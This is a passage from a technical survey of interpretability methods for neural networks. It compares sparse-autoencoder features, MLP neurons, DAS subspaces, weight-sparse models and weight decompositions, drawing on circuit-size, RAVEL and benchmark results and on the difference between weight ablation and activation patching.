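Here c is the cosine between their directions, ρ is the cosine between their coefficients across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the directions and strengths are identical but ρ is 0.8, the formula gives 0.4, above Li's limit of 0.25. It correctly predicted about 99% of the outcomes.

Splitting does not explain most of the failures. Li also replaced each match with the best weighted sum of all the features in the second SAE. In layer 6 of DINOv2, this raised the number of passing pairs only from 304 to 345, out of 2,560. So even if two SAEs share a subspace, their features can be active on different tokens, and removing them has different effects. Projecting out the whole subspace wouldn't depend on when each feature is active, so it might give more consistent results.

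Changing the random seed can alter results by more than the effect under study. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested interventions with 15 dictionaries, and changing only the seed moved the score by up to 18.4 percentage points. All 15 beat random directions of the same size, but 13 did worse than using the difference between two average states.

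### Dictionaries with random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance. But three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

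They then compared ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with SAEs whose directions had to stay random or nearly random. In one test, they edited the model's state for "Paris" so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.72. SAEs with completely random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, and those whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values scored 0.73.

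The last group was not fully random, since a cosine of 0.8 allows up to 36% of a direction's squared length to be learned. The completely random dictionaries scored lower, which suggests that this learning matters. But the test also trains a mask to choose which of 73,728 features to edit, so a good score may partly reflect that choice rather than the features themselves. Similarly, a trained subspace can steer a model without being part of its normal computation.

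## Do dictionary features or neurons locate mechanisms better?

A major argument for dictionary features is that they seemed to give much smaller circuits than neurons. The clearest evidence came from experiments on subject–verb agreement, but most of the difference in size disappeared when another group measured the neurons at a different point in the MLP.

### The original comparison

Marks and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B using four kinds of sentence, from simple ones such as "The parents" to harder ones such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the model has to ignore the nearer noun. They estimated the effect of every dictionary feature in the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream, kept the features with the largest effects, and set everything else to its mean. Then they did the same with neurons.

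| Model | Features that recover most of the behaviour | Neurons that recover half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | about 100 | about 1,500 |
| Gemma 2 2B | about 500 | about 50,000 |

The contrast was the same for completeness. Ablating a few features was enough to destroy the models' performance, while doing the same damage with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

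The method favoured the features in two ways. First, a feature circuit could include the dictionary's error term, which counted as one component even though it is a whole vector. Marks and colleagues acknowledged that this was unfair to neurons and also tested circuits without error terms. Removing the error terms in the residual stream severely disrupted the models, while removing those in the attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

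They explain in a footnote that they used "neuron" for any coordinate of a state, whether or not a nonlinearity came before it. Their MLP neurons were therefore entries of the output m, after the down-projection W₂, and not entries of the inner state z, where the activation function acts on each number separately.

### Measuring before the down-projection

Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison in Llama 3.1 8B. For each kind of sentence, they used 300 pairs of prompts to find circuits and 40 new pairs to test them. They used the same attribution method as before, and circuits made of entries of z were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of entries of m.

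The difference can arise, for example, when a single neuron carries the whole behaviour. The neuron's effect on the MLP output is its activation times one column of W₂, which generally has nonzero entries in all 4,096 coordinates. If each coordinate contributes equally to the answer, we need 2,048 of them to recover half the behaviour, but only one entry of z to recover all of it.

We can also view the neurons as a dictionary for the MLP output. If w_i is the i-th column of W₂, then

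m = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_n w_n

apart from a constant bias in models that have one. Zeroing neuron i subtracts z_i w_i from the output, just as removing a dictionary feature subtracts its coefficient times its direction. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer, or 3.5 directions per dimension of the output, compared with eight in the SAEs that Arora and colleagues used. The neurons reproduce the output exactly, so they need no error term. Both sides of the comparison are therefore dictionaries, but the model itself computes with one of them, while researchers fitted the other afterwards.

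### Separating the basis from the attribution method

Moving from m to z closed most of the gap between neurons and features, but features still gave somewhat smaller circuits. Arora and colleagues closed the rest by changing how they chose the neurons.

The test of a circuit is the same whichever attribution method selected its components, so a bad method can make the circuit larger than necessary but can't make one that is too small pass. Each published circuit size is therefore only an upper limit on the smallest adequate circuit in its basis. One method needed 50,000 neurons in Gemma 2 2B, but a smaller set might pass the same test.

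Both groups first used integrated gradients. This method averages the gradient at ten points between a component's value on one prompt and its value on the paired prompt, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two values. It allows for some curvature but can be noisy in deep models.

The replacement was RelP, which needs only one gradient per prompt. RelP computes this gradient as if parts of the network were linear, by fixing the divisor in each normalisation step, the attention pattern, and the factor by which the activation function scales its input at their current values. Each neuron in Llama still multiplies two numbers that both depend on the layer's input, so scoring by gradient times input would count the neuron's output twice. RelP corrects this by halving the gradient at that multiplication. The scores at one layer then add up to the same total as those at the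 next.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the SAE features. RelP also improved circuits made of MLP outputs and residual coordinates, slightly improved those made of SAE features of the MLP output, and did not improve those made of SAE features of the residual stream. So the factor of 100 came from the change of basis, and the better attribution method closed the small remaining gap between neurons and SAE features.

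RelP's advantage may not extend to larger components. When Arora and colleagues used it to find circuits of whole heads and MLPs in Llama 3.1 8B, its average error over five tasks was 0.08, the same as for ordinary attribution patching.

### Does the reversal hold up?

The replacement value made little difference to the ranking. The main tests set everything outside the circuit to its mean. In another experiment, Arora and colleagues chose components from single prompts instead of pairs and tested the circuits with both means and zeros. With either value, the entries of z gave the smallest circuits and RelP beat integrated gradients.

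In Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, moving from m to z again made circuits about 100 times smaller and brought neurons close to SAE features. Increasing the dictionary from about 16,000 features to 65,000 in the 2B model made little difference.

Gemma 2 2B is one of the two models in the original study. Dividing that study's 50,000 neurons by 100 gives 500, the number of features in its circuit. This suggests that the choice of coordinates could explain most of the original gap, but the check is rough because the 50,000 included coordinates of the attention outputs and the residual stream, and the two groups measured circuit size differently.

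*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a study that breaks weight matrices into learned parts, cites the result as a counterargument to its own claim that neurons are often the wrong units. The evidence for this reversal is limited, because the main comparison covers one grammatical choice in short template sentences. A small circuit is also not necessarily one that people can understand.

Arora and colleagues say their main limitation is that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons with large effects. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's answer, usually in the way the group's name suggests.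 For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. This is good evidence about those 23 neurons, but it leaves more than 200 others unexplained.

They also left 12 neurons out of these case studies because those neurons were always active and appeared in every circuit. This makes sense if the aim is to find what is specific to a task. But the model may still depend on the constant offset that such neurons supply, as LLaMA2-7B depends on its massive activations.

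A single neuron can also combine several functions, in which case ablating it removes all of them at once. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) splits each neuron's weight vector into directions that each strongly affect a small set of words. A language model then described each direction and wrote examples that fit the description. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, these examples activated the neuron more than neutral ones did for 71% of the directions. The best result for SAE features matched to the same neurons was 49%. Those SAEs had been trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to break up neurons, so the comparison doesn't show that they are worse in general.

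### RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared bases in Llama 2 7B by whether they could separate different facts about the same thing, rather than by circuit size. Korznikov and colleagues' edits to "Paris" were a similar test.

They patched part of the state for one name into a prompt about another. As in the Paris test, the score averages how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same (isolation). The researchers tested the residual stream at the last token of the name, one layer at a time, and reported the best layer. These are the average scores in percent:

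| What the researchers patched | How they chose it | New names | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | No choice | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | Probe | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE features | Probe | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Probe subspace | Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Coordinates | Effect on the output | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS subspace | Effect on the output | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Coordinates, also trained for isolation | Effect on the output | 53.7 | 53.9 |
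| DAS subspace, also trained for isolation | Effect on the output | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The scale makes the weaker methods look better than they are. Doing nothing would score about 50, because it would almost never change the target fact and would leave the others unchanged. Principal components and SAE features scored below that, and single coordinates scored barely above it.

The ranking also reflects how features were selected within each basis. Huang and colleagues used a probe to choose SAE features and principal components, but chose coordinates and DAS subspaces by training on the results of patching. A probe can pick directions that later layers don't use, so the SAE's low score may partly reflect poor selection. Patching with the SAE also left out its reconstruction error, which could have disturbed facts that should have stayed the same. The only fairly clean comparison is between coordinates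 and DAS subspaces, which were chosen using the same kind of training signal.

The training objective also mattered. Training DAS to leave other attributes unchanged, as well as to make the intended change, raised its score on new prompts from 57.3 to 65.6. But with all five supervised methods, changing a city's country still tended to change its language, and latitude and longitude were similarly entangled. Because this happened with every method, it seems more likely to be a property of the model than of any one basis.

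### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues removed much of the problem with selection in their benchmark by using the same method to choose coordinates, principal components and SAE features. For each, they trained a mask to select which ones to patch. For DAS, they trained the directions themselves, as is usual.

The results here come from two of the benchmark's four tasks, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. One was multiple-choice science questions, where the researchers looked for the position of the right answer and for its letter. The other was two-digit addition, where they looked for the carried 1. For example, 17 + 25 needs a carry and 30 + 47 doesn't, so patching only the carry from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42.

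The table shows how often patching gave the predicted answer, in percent. The first number is the average over layers, and the number in brackets is for the best layer.

| Variable and model | Coordinates | Principal components | SAE features | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, Gemma | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 88 (94) |
| Answer letter, Llama | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 88 (99) |
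| Answer position, Gemma | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 76 (88) |
| Answer position, Llama | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 74 (84) |
| Carried 1, Gemma | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 31 (35) |
| Carried 1, Llama | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 54 (65) |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS is best and that SAE features are no better than neurons. The averages on these two tasks support this, since DAS beats the coordinates in five of the six rows. But if we compare the best layers, each wins three rows. DAS's advantage therefore comes partly from working in more layers, and it doesn't always find a better representation in the best layer.

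Like Marks and colleagues, Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate of a state, and here the states come from the residual stream. Neither this benchmark nor RAVEL tests MLP neurons, the entries of z that did so well in Arora and colleagues' experiments. The results are evidence against using these SAE features to isolate a chosen variable, but they provide little evidence about MLP neurons.

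Coordinates can score highly even if no small group of them holds the variable, because a mask can select many at once. A random half of the coordinates would carry about half of any signal. In RAVEL, patching more dimensions usually changed the target fact more often but left fewer of the other facts intact.

The benchmark also compares methods for finding circuits of heads and MLPs, and the results depend on which values replace the ablated activations. On IOI in GPT-2 small, attribution patching had an error of 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. However, the test also replaced everything outside the circuit with counterfactual values, which favours circuits chosen with those values. In a small model trained to contain a known circuit, using means identified the right connections slightly better than using counterfactual values (0.78 against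 0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that outside teams later improved substantially on the benchmark's scores for locating variables with nonlinear methods. This may mean that the models store some variables along curves, which no choice of straight directions would capture. But Sutter and colleagues found with untrained models that a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map can do much of the computation itself. Better scores alone therefore don't show that the map has found the model's own variable.

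### Which basis can people interpret?

People may find features easier to understand than neurons even if both give equally small circuits. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether people find features easier to understand, using 481 participants and two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. The study did not use ablation.

The experiment compared 80 neurons from each network with matching dictionary directions, one per neuron. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a direction, next to nine contrasting images. They then had to choose which of two new images shared the pattern in the first nine. The choice was easy when those nine had an obvious pattern, such as yellow vehicles, but participants had to guess when the images showed several unrelated things.

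Participants did better with dictionary directions than with neurons, and the gap grew in deeper layers. The choice of basis also changed how the networks compared, since ResNet50 appeared more interpretable than VGG16 when participants judged dictionary directions but not when they judged neurons.

Colin and colleagues explain this by how closely each network's directions follow its neurons. For a direction d in a layer of p neurons, they measured

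alignment = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries and ‖d‖₂ is its length. The result is 1 if the direction is a single neuron and 0 if it uses all neurons equally. In a layer of 100 neurons, a direction that uses four of them equally scores 0.89. ResNet50's directions were less aligned with its neurons, so judging the network one neuron at a time hid more of its structure.

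The neurons in this study were followed by a ReLU, so the objection to the neurons in the original circuit comparison doesn't apply. However, participants judged only whether a pattern was recognisable. The researchers used gradients to check that the directions mattered to the classifiers, but a direction can be easy to recognise without being a separate step in the computation.

### Training with sparse weights

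Researchers can train a model so that its own coordinates are easier to use, instead of searching for a better basis after training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models in which training forces most weights to be exactly zero, so each neuron can read from only a few residual coordinates and write to only a few.

The limit on nonzero weights gives the residual coordinates a special role that they lack in an ordinary transformer. Rotating the residual stream by Q replaces W₂ with QW₂. If W₂ is mostly zeros, QW₂ usually isn't, so most rotations would break the limit. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs leaves the number of zeros unchanged.

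Averaged over the researchers' tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models with a similar pretraining loss. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. The comparison shows that the sparse models' computations line up better with the components the researchers chose. A dense model might also have a small circuit along rotated directions, so the dense models may not need 16 times as many parts in every basis.

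A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. One weight can still take part in several circuits and contribute differently to each.

The drawback is that this explains a new model rather than an existing one. To partly address the problem, the researchers also trained a sparse model together with linear maps to and from an existing dense model, so that a computation could pass through a mixture of sparse and dense layers. The maps offer a way to relate the sparse model's circuits to the dense model, but they add another learned change of basis.

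### Dividing the weights instead of the activations

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* starts from a finished model and divides its weights. Each weight matrix W becomes a sum of simple matrices:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

On input x, the c-th part computes v_c·x and outputs that multiple of u_c. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact. The matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so a part need not match a neuron, and a part of an attention layer can span several heads.

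A second network estimates how important each part is at each token, as a number g_c between 0 and 1. The researchers then multiply each part by a number m_c, which can be anything from g_c to 1. A part with g_c = 1 therefore stays unchanged, while a part with g_c = 0 can be kept, shrunk by any amount or removed. The output should hardly change, whatever combination of unimportant parts is shrunk or removed.

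A useless decomposition could pass the easier test of removing all the unimportant parts together. For each training example, we could invent a separate set of weights that produces the right output, and call the other sets unimportant for that example. This decomposition would be a lookup table and would not describe the network's method. The stricter test rules it out because any combination of the other sets can stay in the sum, and they will interfere with the right output.

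There are far too many combinations to test them all, so the method tries random ones during training and uses gradients to search for the most harmful ones. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, it found about 10,000 parts in use, of which 205 on average were active at a given token.

With only those active parts, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after 11.8% of its training. Random partial removal of the unimportant parts gave a loss of 2.84. A search for harmful combinations did much more damage. The edited model's predictions diverged from the original's by 0.83 nats after 20 search steps and by 40.2 nats after 320. The decomposition therefore does not strictly meet its own requirement.

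The researchers would like more robustness but doubt that complete robustness is desirable, because a search over thousands of unused parts may find a combination whose tiny effects add up, even if nobody would make that edit in practice. They suggest requiring robustness to the ablations that people are likely to perform. This standard is reasonable for editing a model, but it means that whether a part counts as unimportant depends on which combinations the researchers consider realistic.

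The researchers also compared the weight decomposition with transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. The weight decomposition preserved the model's performance better for the same number of active parts. It no longer had a clear lead when the researchers trained both on the same objectives, although the transcoders did worse when the test differed from their training objective.

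### Why ablating weights and patching activations can disagree

The weight decomposition method still implicitly chooses a replacement activation, although it was presented as avoiding this choice. Removing the part u_c v_cᵀ deletes the contribution (v_c·x)u_c, which is the same as setting v_c·x to zero.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* proves in general that projecting a direction out of one component's weights produces the same later values in the network as projecting it out of that component's activations and recomputing everything downstream. An activation patch can give a different result because it inserts a value from another input instead of zero.

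Suppose a component contributes βα(x) to the score on input x. On input B, the two experiments change the score by

patching from A: β[α(A) − α(B)]

ablating the weights: −βα(B)

Patching measures the difference between the inputs, and weight ablation measures the component's whole contribution on one of them, so the size of one result doesn't limit the size of the other.

For example, let a model answer "yes" when its score is positive. Three components each contribute 1 on input A and −0.5 on input B, and a constant adds 0.5. The score is 3.5 on A and −1 on B. These are the effects of intervening on B:

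| Intervention on B | Change in score | New score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 | No |
| Patch one component from A | +1.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Ablate one component's weights | +0.5 | −0.5 | No |
| Ablate all three components' weights | +1.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

Patching makes every component look sufficient to change the answer, while ablating the weights one component at a time makes none of them look necessary. The example is linear, so no component compensates for the loss of another. The opposite can also happen when a component contributes the same large amount on both inputs. Patching it does nothing, but deleting its weights removes that amount and may change the answer.

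Weight edits and activation patches can also differ in scope. A weight edit applies to every token of every input, while a patch often replaces an activation at one token in one run. If a head contributes at several positions, patching one of them is a different intervention from editing the head's weights, even when both set its output to zero.
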